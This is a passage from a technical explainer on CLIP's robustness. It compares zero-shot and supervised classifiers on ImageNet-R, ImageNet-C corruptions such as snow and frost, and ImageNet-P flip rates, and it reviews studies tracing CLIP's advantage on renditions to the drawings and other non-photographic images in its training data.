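Wortsman and colleagues found that accuracy stays high all along the straight line between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights. This is surprising because averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting points usually gives a network no better than guessing, since the same weight can have a different role in each. The fine-tuned model, however, began as the zero-shot model and moved away from it gradually. Wortsman and colleagues left open exactly why averaging works.

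The linear probe is easier to analyse because both models use the same encoder, so averaging their weights is exactly the same as averaging the scores they give each class. When the two classifiers disagree, the average tends to agree with the one that has the bigger margin between its top two classes. For example, if the zero-shot classifier scores "goldfinch" 4 points above "strawberry" for a cartoon, and the probe scores "strawberry" 1 point above "goldfinch", the average puts "goldfinch" ahead by 1.5 points.

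Wortsman and colleagues found that these margins were larger for the probe on ImageNet and for the zero-shot classifier on shifted images. When the two disagreed, the averaged classifier gave the zero-shot answer more often than the probe's on every shifted test except ImageNetV2. It therefore tends to follow whichever of the two is better suited to the picture, without checking whether the picture is a photograph or a cartoon.

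Later, *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* trained a fine-tuned model to reproduce the equal average's predictions. This improved results considerably over ordinary fine-tuning, but it did less well than the paper's own fine-tuning method, especially on shifted images.

### Newer CLIP models

By early 2024, the best zero-shot classifiers lost little accuracy on ImageNet-R. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *EVA-CLIP-18B* that their model, which has 18 billion parameters and was trained on about 2 billion image-text pairs, scored 95.7%. They list similar scores for several models from other teams, including 95.7% for InternVL-C and 95.8% for a version of SigLIP. Since accuracy on photographs of the same classes can't exceed 100%, a model that scores 95.7% on renditions loses at most 4.3 percentage points.

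In the same paper, Sun and colleagues also give a much smaller gap of 0.2 points between EVA-CLIP-18B's accuracy on ImageNet (83.8%) and its average over ImageNet and five related tests (83.6%). This gap is easy to misread because the average mixes tests with different numbers of classes. High scores on the two 200-class tests, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, offset losses on the two related tests that use all 1,000 classes, ImageNetV2 (77.9%) and ImageNet-Sketch (74.7%).

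Meta's 2025 paper on DINOv3, a family of image encoders trained without captions, reports that a linear probe on EVA-CLIP-18B's embeddings scores 85.2% on ImageNet-R, 10.5 points below the model's zero-shot score. The 2021 results suggest that the linear probe causes a good part of this gap, since the best CLIP model of that year scored about 4 to 5 points lower on renditions with a linear probe than zero-shot.

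However, Sun and colleagues compared each picture with text embeddings of the class names, while the DINOv3 team trained a new classifier, called a linear probe, on ImageNet's photographs. The two teams may also have prepared the images differently, so the 10.5-point difference doesn't measure the effect of the probe alone. Linear-probe scores allow a fair comparison of encoders only when every encoder is tested with the same kind of probe. Comparing DINOv3's linear-probe score with EVA-CLIP-18B's 95.7% would make DINOv3 look worse partly because its probe was trained on ImageNet.

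## How much accuracy do they lose under snow, frost and other corruptions?

CLIP's lead on renditions disappears when the test images are corrupted photographs. Wang and colleagues ran their four pairs of classifiers on the released ImageNet-C files and averaged each score over the five severities. The supervised model was more accurate than CLIP in 59 of the 60 comparisons (15 corruptions for each of the four pairs). The exception was snow with a ViT-B/32 image encoder.

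| Classifier | Clean | Snow | Frost | Fog | Brightness | Mean of 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 76.13% | 32.53% | 38.14% | 45.83% | 68.02% | 39.17% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 59.85% | 22.68% | 26.98% | 38.55% | 50.35% | 26.67% |
| ViT-B/32, supervised | 78.73% | 31.50% | 38.99% | 56.81% | 67.77% | 50.79% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 63.40% | 34.29% | 37.13% | 46.52% | 57.62% | 40.31% |
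| ViT-B/16, supervised | 84.20% | 60.48% | 59.03% | 61.48% | 78.18% | 60.12% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 68.43% | 43.52% | 42.72% | 51.53% | 62.33% | 43.87% |

Nearly all of these classifiers do poorly on snow. The supervised ResNet-50 mislabels two thirds of the snowy photographs, and CLIP's ResNet-50 mislabels more than three quarters. The supervised ViT-B/16 does far better than the rest, and is slightly more accurate on snowy photographs than CLIP's ResNet-50 is on clean ones. The ResNet-101 models, which the table leaves out, perform similarly to the ResNet-50 models. On snow, the supervised ResNet-101 is 36.5% accurate and CLIP's is 28.3% accurate.

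### Which kind of classifier loses more?

CLIP starts 15 to 16 points behind on clean photographs, so its lower scores on snow don't by themselves mean that snow does it more harm. The accuracy drop and the retained accuracy work out as follows:

| Classifier | Snow: drop | Snow: retained | Frost: drop | Frost: retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 43.6 points | 42.7% | 38.0 points | 50.1% |
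| ResNet-50, CLIP | 37.2 points | 37.9% | 32.9 points | 45.1% |
| ViT-B/32, supervised | 47.2 points | 40.0% | 39.7 points | 49.5% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 29.1 points | 54.1% | 26.3 points | 58.6% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 23.7 points | 71.8% | 25.2 points | 70.1% |
| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 24.9 points | 63.6% | 25.7 points | 62.4% |

With a ResNet-50, CLIP loses 37 points of accuracy under snow and the supervised model loses 44, but CLIP keeps a smaller share of its original accuracy. With a ViT-B/32, CLIP does better on both measures. With a ViT-B/16, it does worse on both, although the two drops differ by only about a point.

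By a rough estimate, CLIP's ResNet-50 has slightly positive effective robustness, meaning that it is more accurate on corrupted images than ImageNet-trained models with the same clean accuracy. The estimate uses a straight line through two supervised networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. AlexNet's clean accuracy is 56.5%, and it labels about 13.5% of snowy images correctly, as calculated from the corruption errors that Hendrycks and Dietterich published. At CLIP's clean accuracy of 59.85%, the line predicts about 17% on snow. CLIP reaches 22.7%, about 6 points more, and the same calculation for frost also gives about 6 points. Because a line through two networks is a weak baseline, the estimate mainly shows that CLIP's ResNet-50 is no worse on snow than expected from its clean accuracy.

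Wang and colleagues claim that CLIP is generally less robust than supervised models to synthetic shifts. Their results support this almost without exception if it means that CLIP labels fewer corrupted images correctly. CLIP also retains less of its accuracy, averaged over the 15 corruptions, than the supervised model in all four pairs. The supervised ResNet-50 retains 51% and CLIP's retains 45%, but the gap for ViT-B/32 is only 65% to 64%.

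CLIP's average drop in accuracy is smaller than its counterpart's in three of the four pairs and half a point larger in the fourth. Averaged over the pairs, CLIP trails by 15.6 points on clean photographs and by 12.8 on corrupted ones, so most of its deficit on ImageNet-C is already present on clean photographs. Wang and colleagues describe CLIP's effective robustness outside the natural shifts as comparable to that of supervised models. They base their negative verdict on relative robustness, which they define as the difference in accuracy on the altered images.

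That difference makes the supervised model the better choice for sorting snowy photographs into ImageNet's classes, but it is weak evidence about whether CLIP's training makes an encoder more fragile.

### What other comparisons found

A larger comparison finds almost no difference in the share of accuracy retained. Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured 326 image classifiers on several kinds of robustness. One of their analyses sets 24 vision-language models, meaning CLIP and similar models that match images with text, against supervised versions of the same image encoders:

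| Average over the models | Supervised | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 81% | 74% |
| Retained on ImageNet-C | 62% | 60% |
| Retained on five sets of renditions and other altered styles | 56% | 100% |

The 2-point difference on ImageNet-C is not statistically significant, even at a lenient significance level of 0.2. The difference on renditions and altered styles is very large. Multiplying the averages gives an accuracy on corrupted images of roughly 50% for the supervised models and 44% for the vision-language models. The supervised models still do better, mainly because they are more accurate to begin with.

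Hesse and colleagues also list a CLIP model and a supervised ResNet-50 that both score 76% on clean images. Under corruption, CLIP retains 76% of its accuracy and the ResNet-50 retains 51%, so they label about 58% and 39% of corrupted images correctly. But the CLIP model uses a ViT-L/14, a transformer that is much larger than the ResNet-50 and a newer type of network. In a separate analysis of networks of similar size, transformers retained 69% of their accuracy under corruption and convolutional networks, which include ResNets, retained 62%. Part of CLIP's advantage therefore probably comes from the type of encoder.

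*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2024) compared supervised and CLIP versions of a ViT-B/16 and of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. The supervised models did better on ImageNet-C and most of the other robustness sets, while the CLIP models did better on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Clean accuracy was 85.5% for the supervised models, against 67.0% and 66.3% for the CLIP models. The supervised models had also trained on ImageNet-21K before ImageNet, so the results compare CLIP with a strong supervised recipe rather than with training on ImageNet alone.

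### Is the ViT-B/32 result real?

CLIP's one win on snow depends on an unusually low score for the supervised ViT-B/32. That network beats the supervised ResNet-50 by almost 12 points on average across the corruptions, but scores a point lower on snow. It trails the supervised ViT-B/16 by 29 points on snow and 20 on frost. On the other 13 corruptions, it trails by an average of only 7 points and is ahead on one of them, contrast.

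CLIP's two vision transformers are only 9 points apart on snow, although they also differ in patch size, with one using 32-pixel patches and the other 16-pixel patches. The larger patches might still make flakes harder to separate from the object.

Different training data could explain some of it, since at least one of the supervised vision transformers had probably seen more than ImageNet. The effect of extra data on ImageNet-C is large, as *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) shows with networks of the same two designs:

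| Supervised network | Training data | Clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet only | 73.4% | 48.8% |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 81.3% | 62.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 77.9% | 52.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet | 84.0% | 65.8% |

Pre-training on ImageNet-21K adds about 14 points on ImageNet-C for either patch size. With the same training data, the two designs differ by only 3 or 4 points, whereas the two supervised vision transformers in Wang and colleagues' comparison differ by more than 9. So it is quite possible that their ViT-B/16 had the benefit of more data, or a better recipe, than their ViT-B/32. (The scores don't line up exactly between the two papers, because the 2021 averages cover 19 corruptions and most of those networks take larger images, 384 pixels a side.)

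But less training data should hurt a network on most corruptions, and the supervised ViT-B/32 struggles mainly with snow and frost. It also retains less accuracy under brightness than the supervised ResNet-50 does. Snow, frost and brightness all push parts of the picture towards white, so my guess is that the network trained with little variation in brightness, or that someone scaled its pixel values wrongly before the test. If the supervised ViT-B/32 trailed the supervised ViT-B/16 by 9 points on snow, as CLIP's ViT-B/32 trails CLIP's ViT-B/16, it would score about 51%, far above CLIP's 34%. This one odd row is therefore weak evidence that CLIP handles snow better than supervised networks do.

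The ViT-B/16 comparison may be misleading in the opposite direction. If the supervised model was trained on ImageNet-21K, its 16-point lead over CLIP in average accuracy across corruptions overstates what training on ImageNet alone achieves. The ImageNet-only ViT-B/16 in the 2021 paper leads CLIP's 43.9% by only about 8 points and retains 67% of its accuracy, close to CLIP's 64%.

### Snow and frost compared with noise, blur and digital corruptions

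Averaging Wang and colleagues' scores within each group of corruptions and dividing by clean accuracy gives the share retained:

| Classifier | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, supervised | 35% | 46% | 61% | 60% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 28% | 38% | 58% | 51% |
| ViT-B/32, supervised | 54% | 61% | 62% | 79% |
| ViT-B/32, CLIP | 56% | 56% | 69% | 71% |
| ViT-B/16, supervised | 63% | 66% | 77% | 77% |
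| ViT-B/16, CLIP | 55% | 57% | 73% | 69% |

Noise lowers accuracy the most for every classifier here, although blur is nearly as bad for CLIP's vision transformers. The lowest accuracy is 12%, from CLIP's ResNet-50 on images with impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels into extreme values.

Weather looks like one of the milder groups of corruptions because brightness and fog raise its average. CLIP's ViT-B/16 retains 91% of its accuracy under brightness and 75% under fog, compared with 64% under snow and 62% under frost. For CLIP's ResNet-50, snow reduces accuracy as much as the average blur does.

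CLIP compares best with the supervised models under fog, where it retains a larger share of its accuracy in all four pairs, by 1 to 6 points. It also retains a larger share in three of the four pairs under reduced contrast. The results may be alike because fog and low contrast both wash out the picture while leaving most outlines in place.

CLIP compares worst on digital corruptions other than contrast. With a ViT-B/16, it trails the supervised model by about 22 points under pixelation and under elastic distortion, which warps small regions of the picture. Between the same two models, the gap is 17 points under snow, barely more than the 16 points on clean photographs. Some of CLIP's low average on ImageNet-C therefore comes from corruptions other than weather.

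### How accuracy falls as the corruption gets stronger

Accuracy on the most severely corrupted images is lower than an average over all five severities suggests. In *BATCLIP*, Maharana, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested zero-shot CLIP at each severity with several image encoders. Accuracy fell noticeably at severity 1 for most corruptions and kept falling as severity rose. With a ViT-B/16, accuracy fell from 67.7% on clean ImageNet photographs to an average of 24.5% at severity 5.

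Maharana and colleagues used one prompt template and 5,000 images per corruption, while Wang and colleagues used 80 templates and all 50,000 images. The two sets of clean scores are within a point of each other, so combining them gives a fair idea of how accuracy is spread over the severities. If $\bar{A}$ is the average over all five severities and $A_5$ the accuracy at severity 5, then the average over severities 1 to 4 is

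$$\bar{A}_{1\text{–}4} = \frac{5\bar{A} - A_5}{4}$$

For CLIP with a ViT-B/16, this gives:

| Corruption | Average, severities 1–5 | Severity 5 | Estimated average, severities 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 43.5% | 32.3% | 46% |
| Frost | 42.7% | 29.9% | 46% |
| Fog | 51.5% | 35.9% | 55% |
| Brightness | 62.3% | 54.2% | 64% |
| Gaussian noise | 39.5% | 11.2% | 47% |
| Elastic distortion | 41.3% | 12.7% | 48% |
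| Contrast | 47.9% | 17.2% | 56% |
| All 15 corruptions | 43.9% | 24.5% | 49% |

Snow, frost and Gaussian noise are about equally hard over the first four severities, but at severity 5 CLIP labels almost three times as many snowy images correctly as noisy ones. Snow and frost lower accuracy early and then at a moderate rate, whereas noise and elastic distortion lower it sharply at the end of the scale. Snow will therefore rank among the easier corruptions in tests that use only severity 5, but it may not in tests that use mild severities.

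The severity 5 scores seem reliable. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists nearly the same accuracies for unmodified CLIP, with 32.6% on snow, 30.7% on frost and 25.7% on average. Maharana and colleagues measured 25.7% on snow and 25.8% on frost with a ViT-B/32.

Snow and noise change places in a small student project too. Chandhok and Tandon (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Foundational models show Robust Visual Perception?*, corrupted photographs from PASCAL VOC, an older collection with 20 broad classes, and classified them with CLIP and two other models:

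| CLIP with a ViT-B encoder, on PASCAL VOC | Clean | Severity 2 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 94.2% | 81.0% | 72.6% |
| Fog | 94.2% | 92.7% | 82.5% |
| Motion blur | 94.2% | 88.3% | 57.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 94.2% | 87.6% | 36.3% |

Snow is the most harmful of these corruptions at severity 2 but the second least harmful at severity 5. Severity levels aren't matched between corruptions because each corruption has its own hand-picked settings.

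Under the strongest snow, CLIP keeps 77% of its accuracy on PASCAL VOC but only 48% on ImageNet. The difference in the number of classes probably explains much of this gap. A dog in a snowy photograph is easy to tell from a bus or a bottle, but it is much harder to identify its breed among the many in ImageNet. Someone who needs only broad categories can expect smaller losses than the ImageNet-C scores suggest.

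The two other models in the project lost less accuracy than CLIP under snow. CoCa, which was trained both to match images with text and to write captions, fell from 97.0% to 86.5% at severity 5. BLIP-2, also trained to write captions, started at only 81.0% but fell to 76.6%, which was still above CLIP. Chandhok and Tandon credit the caption training, but they didn't control for the amount of data or model size, so either could be responsible.

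Mild noise may also matter less than the ImageNet averages suggest. In a test on two concepts, *SwordBench* found that Gaussian noise visibly reduced CLIP's accuracy only at severity 3 and above, and shot noise only at severity 4 and above. With so few concepts, this is better evidence of variation between classes than of how CLIP performs in general.

### How often snow changes the predicted label

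A classifier watching a snowy scene through a camera may change its answer from one moment to the next even though the object stays put. ImageNet-P, a companion to ImageNet-C, measures this with short sequences of frames in which a perturbation changes slightly at each step. It includes snow but not frost or fog. For the snow sequences, the flip probability is the share of consecutive frames between which the top-ranked label changes. The flip rate divides this by AlexNet's:

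$$\text{flip rate} = 100 \times \frac{\text{flip probability of the classifier}}{\text{flip probability of AlexNet}}$$

Lower is better, and a score above 100 means that the label changes more often than AlexNet's. Wang and colleagues' results for snow are:

| Image encoder | Supervised | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63.0 | 118.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 58.8 | 104.1 |
| ViT-B/32 | 34.9 | 71.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 19.9 | 55.0 |

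CLIP's label changes 1.8 to 2.8 times as often as the supervised model's. This is a clearer disadvantage than any in the ImageNet-C snow results, because it is large in every pair. CLIP's lower clean accuracy probably contributes, since a small change in the image can switch the label of a classifier that often gives two labels similar scores. Lower accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because CLIP's ResNet-50 is slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean photographs and still changes its label 18% more often in snow.

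The choice of encoder affects robustness to corruption about as much as the training does. CLIP with a ViT-B/16 loses less accuracy under snow than the supervised ResNet-50, although CLIP is less accurate on clean images.

A classifier can have a low flip rate and still be wrong. One that answers "goldfinch" to every picture never changes its label, so its flip rate is zero, the best possible score. The supervised ViT-B/32 may be consistently wrong on snow, which would explain how it can do so badly on ImageNet-C's snow and yet have a snow flip rate of 34.9, in line with its average of 35.3 over all ten perturbations.

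The other possibility is an error in that network's results, and a second measurement also suggests one. Wang and colleagues report how much the top five labels are reshuffled between frames, relative to AlexNet. The supervised ViT-B/32 scores between 42 and 69 on nine of the ten perturbations but 189 on small sideways shifts of the picture, even though its top label is quite stable under those shifts.

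## Why does CLIP recognise renditions that ImageNet-trained models miss?

CLIP differs from an ImageNet-trained classifier in at least five ways that could explain its lead on ImageNet-R. It learned from different images, from far more of them, from captions instead of class labels, and with a contrastive loss, which trains it to tell matching image-caption pairs from mismatched ones. It often also has a different type of image encoder. The encoder is unlikely to be the main cause, because CLIP leads by 25 to 30 points even over supervised models with the same type of encoder. The number of images is also unlikely to be the main cause, because training on a random subset of the same data leaves effective robustness unchanged.

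Several teams have trained small CLIP models from scratch, changing one thing at a time to separate the remaining causes. Their results suggest that the main cause is the training images, particularly the renditions among them.

### The same images, with captions or with class labels

If captions made CLIP robust, a CLIP model should do better on renditions than a classifier trained on the same images. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* tests this with ImageNet-Captions, a set of 463,622 ImageNet training images with their original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags. About 94% of these texts contain the name of the image's class. The researchers trained a CLIP model on the images and texts, and an ordinary classifier with the same ResNet-50 encoder on the images and class labels.

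The classifier came out far more accurate on ordinary photographs, so the fair comparison is with classifiers that saw fewer of the images and ended up near CLIP's ImageNet accuracy:

| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 30% of the images | 29.3% | 10.8% |
| CLIP, all images | 31.5% | 10.9% |
| Classifier, 40% of the images | 33.8% | 13.0% |
| CLIP, all images, with OpenAI's text encoder | 38.3% | 15.5% |
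| Classifier, 60% of the images | 41.2% | 16.7% |
| Classifier, all images | 48.7% | 21.6% |

A straight line between the results of the two smallest classifiers predicts that a classifier with CLIP's ImageNet accuracy would score about 12% on renditions. CLIP scored 10.9%, which is if anything slightly worse. Accuracy on both ImageNet and renditions rose when CLIP's training started from the text encoder that OpenAI had trained on 400 million image-text pairs and kept that encoder unchanged. But a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy as this version would also score about 15% on renditions.

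However, ImageNet-Captions consists almost entirely of photographs, so its captions could teach the model little about cartoons. A second experiment in the same paper uses YFCC-15M, the Flickr collection on which CLIP does gain effective robustness. The team started with an image encoder trained on these pictures without any text, using SimCLR, a contrastive method that learns to match two altered copies of the same picture. They then searched the captions for ImageNet class names, which gave them about 1.7 million labelled images, and fine-tuned the encoder as a classifier on those. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on shifted images, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on all the pictures and captions. Both retained about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy, so crude labels were nearly as good as full captions here.

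The contrastive loss doesn't explain CLIP's robustness either. SimCLRv2 and two related methods had little or no effective robustness when trained on ImageNet images.

Captions can still help in other ways. Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?*, studied training sets in which some classes are much more common than others. More descriptive captions made CLIP more accurate and made its accuracy on a class depend less on how often the class appeared. CLIP's training also helped because each batch contains only some of the classes, which reduces the advantage of common classes over rare ones. Wen and colleagues got a similar benefit by training a supervised classifier on a changing subset of classes. The benefit from captions concerns rare classes, so it doesn't explain why CLIP does well on drawings of common ones.

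### The same training, with different images

Changing the training images while keeping CLIP's training method has a much larger effect. On the five shifted tests that Crabbé and colleagues use, the CLIP model trained on ImageNet-Captions averages about 10%, while their model trained on YFCC-15M averages 18%. Both models have a ResNet-50 encoder and score about 32% on ImageNet.

In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to six sources of captioned images. Besides YFCC-15M, they used samples from LAION and Conceptual Captions (both gathered from general web pages), the stock-photo site Shutterstock, Wikipedia, and RedCaps (a collection from Reddit). They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder on each source and compared accuracy on shifted images with accuracy on ImageNet.

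All six sources of training data gave the same relation between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on ImageNetV2's ordinary photographs. On ImageNet-R, models trained on LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock did much better than the rest, while models trained on RedCaps did best on ObjectNet's household objects. No source was best on every test set, which is hard to explain if robustness is a general quality that models have to different degrees.

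YFCC is one of the weaker training sources for ImageNet-R, although its pictures come from Flickr, as do most of ImageNet-R's. RedCaps draws on selected sections of Reddit where most images are photographs, which may explain why it helps little with renditions.

When Nguyen and colleagues trained on a mix of 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, the model's effective robustness was between that of models trained on each source alone. Using all 30 million pairs gave the same result. As they varied the proportions, effective robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's. Training on a larger combined dataset can therefore give lower effective robustness than training on its best source alone, even if accuracy is higher.

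### Did CLIP see the test pictures?

ImageNet-R's pictures were already on the internet when its builders collected them, so some could also be in CLIP's training data. OpenAI hasn't released that data, and most studies of the question use the public LAION-400M instead.

Exact or near copies of test images are too rare to matter much. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 297 of the 30,000 ImageNet-R images. Even if a model classified all 297 correctly only because it had memorised them, its score would rise by just 1 point.

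Similar pictures that aren't copies are a more serious possibility. A cartoon goldfinch might be easy for CLIP because LAION contains another cartoon goldfinch by the same artist. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed every LAION image that was closer to a test picture than anything in ImageNet is. They measured closeness by the cosine similarity $s$ between image embeddings from an existing CLIP model. For each test picture $t$, the cut-off is its similarity to the nearest ImageNet training image:

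$$\tau(t) = \max_{x \,\in\, \text{ImageNet}} s(t, x)$$

They deleted a LAION image $x$ if $s(t, x) > \tau(t)$ for any test picture $t$. After that, the closest match to each test picture in LAION was no closer than the one in ImageNet. They started from a version of LAION-400M with about 200 million images, from which they had already removed repeated pictures, and added ImageNet's training images with simple captions. Then they trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 from scratch on each version of the data:

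| Training data | ImageNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|
| LAION and ImageNet | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Without 5.7 million images too close to ImageNet-R | 68.7% | 69.5% |
| Without 12.4 million images too close to any of six test sets | 68.1% | 67.9% |
| For comparison: ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet alone | 77.2% | 39.8% |

Removing the most similar images from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points, or by 5 points after the wider removal. CLIP was still 28 points more accurate than the supervised ResNet-101. The 2023 paper concludes that similar images contribute to CLIP's accuracy but aren't the main cause, and suggests that CLIP learns more general features because its training data is large and varied.

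Similarity does matter when researchers remove much more data. When the same team cut LAION from 200 million images to 100 million by discarding those least like the six test sets, accuracy on ImageNet-R stayed almost the same, at 72.3%, so the discarded half had contributed very little to it. A model trained on another 100 million images, selected without looking at the test sets, reached only 67.1%.

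### Wang and colleagues' overlap test

Wang and colleagues studied overlap by removing test pictures instead of training pictures. They used a CLIP image encoder to find and delete test pictures that closely resembled training pictures, then measured CLIP's accuracy on the rest. Accuracy fell on ImageNetV2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, a set of photographs that a program has repainted in the styles of artworks. They took this as a sign that overlap accounts for at least part of CLIP's robustness on natural shifts.

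The evidence for renditions is weak because the researchers didn't run the test on ImageNet-R. They also had to check for overlap using YFCC100M, a collection of about 100 million Flickr items that they treat as a subset of CLIP's data, so they could have missed overlap with the rest. They expect more overlap with the full data, but nobody outside OpenAI can check.

Removing test pictures that have close matches on the web could also lower accuracy even if CLIP had never seen the matches, because those pictures may simply be typical views of common objects, which any classifier would find easy. Retraining without the matching images avoids this problem because the test stays the same. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed about 274,000 training images that were too close to ImageNetV2, accuracy on ImageNetV2 went from 59.7% to 59.8%. They used LAION rather than OpenAI's data, so the result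 doesn't rule out that overlap raised the original CLIP's accuracy, but it makes the drop on ImageNetV2 after removing test pictures weaker evidence that it did.

### Why removing similar pictures leaves the style behind

The 2023 method would delete a cartoon goldfinch from LAION if it closely resembled one in ImageNet-R. It would keep cartoon goldfinches that look different enough from the test pictures, and probably a cartoon unicorn too, because ImageNet-R has no unicorns. CLIP can still learn from these images how outlines and flat colours represent real things. The experiment shows that CLIP doesn't depend on close matches for particular test pictures, but it can't show how CLIP would do on cartoons if it had never seen one.

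Even after matching on the nearest picture, the reduced LAION data also had many more images close to ImageNet-R than ImageNet did. With "close" defined as at least 90% of the way to the cut-off, it had about 7.4 million such images, compared with about 121,000 in ImageNet.

The 2023 paper acknowledges that it didn't remove whole styles, partly because their boundaries are hard to define. For example, it's unclear whether a photograph of a tattooed arm counts as a sketch. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) attempted to remove whole styles. It estimated that at least 6.4% of the images left after the wider removal were clear renditions, compared with 7.9% before. That 6.4% is about 12 million images, or roughly three quarters of the original number of renditions.

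### Sorting photographs from renditions

The 2024 study needed a training set of LAION's size with almost no renditions in it. Since nobody could sort 200 million pictures by hand, the team trained classifiers to do it:

1. One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous. The main criterion was texture. Pictures with fine, realistic texture counted as natural, and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. Mixed cases, such as a tattoo with the hand clearly visible, were ambiguous.
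2. The team used 13,000 of these images to train several style classifiers, all built on an existing CLIP model, and kept the best one for each style.
3. They set the classifiers to accept an image only when very confident, so that 98% of the accepted images in a validation set had the right label. The price was that the classifiers found only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions.
4. They ran the classifiers on all of LAION. This produced LAION-Natural, with about 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with about 16 million. The remaining 64% went into neither set.

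To check the labels, two more researchers relabelled 3,000 of the images, and the majority vote matched the original label for 93% of them. That agreement is good enough for this purpose, since the classifiers only have to get the clearest cases right.

ImageNet's training set contains few renditions, about 5,000 images (0.4%) under the strict setting and 1.2% under a looser one. This helps explain why Hendrycks and colleagues gained only one point on ImageNet-R by pre-training on the much larger ImageNet-21K. If the extra images in ImageNet-21K are also nearly all photographs, they do little to help a model recognise cartoons.

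The test sets were mixed too. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R pictures that the team labelled by hand, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. So the team also made a cleaned ImageNet-R, which keeps 15,847 of the 30,000 images and all 200 classes.

### What happens when CLIP has seen almost no renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a CLIP ViT-B/32 on LAION-Natural and another on a random LAION sample of the same size. They repeated this at five sizes from 4 million to 57 million images, and divided the first model's accuracy by the second's:

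$$r = \frac{A_{\text{natural images only}}}{A_{\text{random LAION sample}}}$$

On cleaned tests of natural images, $r$ was about 1 or higher, so leaving renditions out of the training data did not reduce accuracy. On most of the cleaned rendition tests, $r$ was about 0.4, so the model trained without renditions lost about 60% of the accuracy that ordinary web data gives. The ratio barely changed with the amount of training data.

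They tabulate accuracy as averages over several tests. The rendition average covers ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and five sets of paintings, clip art, sketches, quick drawings and infographics from a collection called DomainNet. Every model in this table trained on 57 million images:

| Training images | Natural tests | Rendition tests | Rendition tests, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 36.9% | 22.0% | 17.8% |
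| 44 million natural, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% | 40.8% |
| 41 million natural, 16 million renditions | 36.9% | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.6% | 40.7% | 39.6% |

The first two rows give the most informative comparison. Swapping 13 million natural images for renditions raised accuracy on the cleaned rendition tests from 17.8% to 40.8%, with no loss on the natural tests. The training set in the second row contains no ambiguous images, apart from sorting mistakes. A random LAION sample contains many ambiguous images as well as renditions, so either could explain why training on it gives higher accuracy than training on LAION-Natural.

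On the original rendition tests, CLIP trained without renditions averages 54% of the accuracy it reaches when trained on a random sample, and on most of the cleaned tests it reaches about 40%. If OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which scores 69% on ImageNet-R, lost accuracy in the same proportions, it would score about 28% to 37%, a range that includes the supervised ResNet-50's 35%. This rough estimate agrees with the 2024 paper's conclusion that CLIP trained without renditions falls to roughly the level of ImageNet-trained models. It also agrees with the paper's separate results for ImageNet-R, where training on natural images alone removed much of CLIP's effective robustness.

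Some doubt remains because the team didn't control which objects appear in each set. If drawings on the web show ImageNet's classes more often than photographs do, the added renditions could help by supplying more examples of those classes, regardless of style. But those extra examples should also raise accuracy on natural tests, and it hardly changed.

Sorting images by texture is a bigger problem for ImageNet-R than for a set of sketches, because ImageNet-R includes plush toys and bronze sculptures, which have realistic textures. Some toys and sculptures therefore probably stayed in LAION-Natural or went into neither set, so the evidence is stronger for drawings and paintings than for toys and sculptures.

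The largest model in the experiment was also trained on only a seventh as many images as OpenAI's. The ratio stayed steady between 4 million and 57 million images, which suggests that a larger dataset wouldn't change the result, but no one has run the experiment with 400 million natural images.

### How many renditions does CLIP need?

The team also varied the ratio of natural images to renditions while keeping the total fixed. Accuracy across both kinds of test was highest with a fairly even mixture, whatever the total. The exact range is unclear because the paper's main text gives one to three natural images per rendition, while a figure caption gives one to three renditions per natural image. An equal split falls within both ranges.

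In another experiment, they kept the natural images fixed and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on rendition tests, so photographs of goldfinches do teach CLIP something that helps it recognise cartoon goldfinches. But a small number of renditions helped more than a much larger number of extra photographs.

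This fits the result for the random LAION sample. The team estimates that it contained only about 5 to 8 million renditions, but training on it worked about as well for recognising renditions as training on the mixture with 13 million. The team thinks the sample's many ambiguous images probably helped too.

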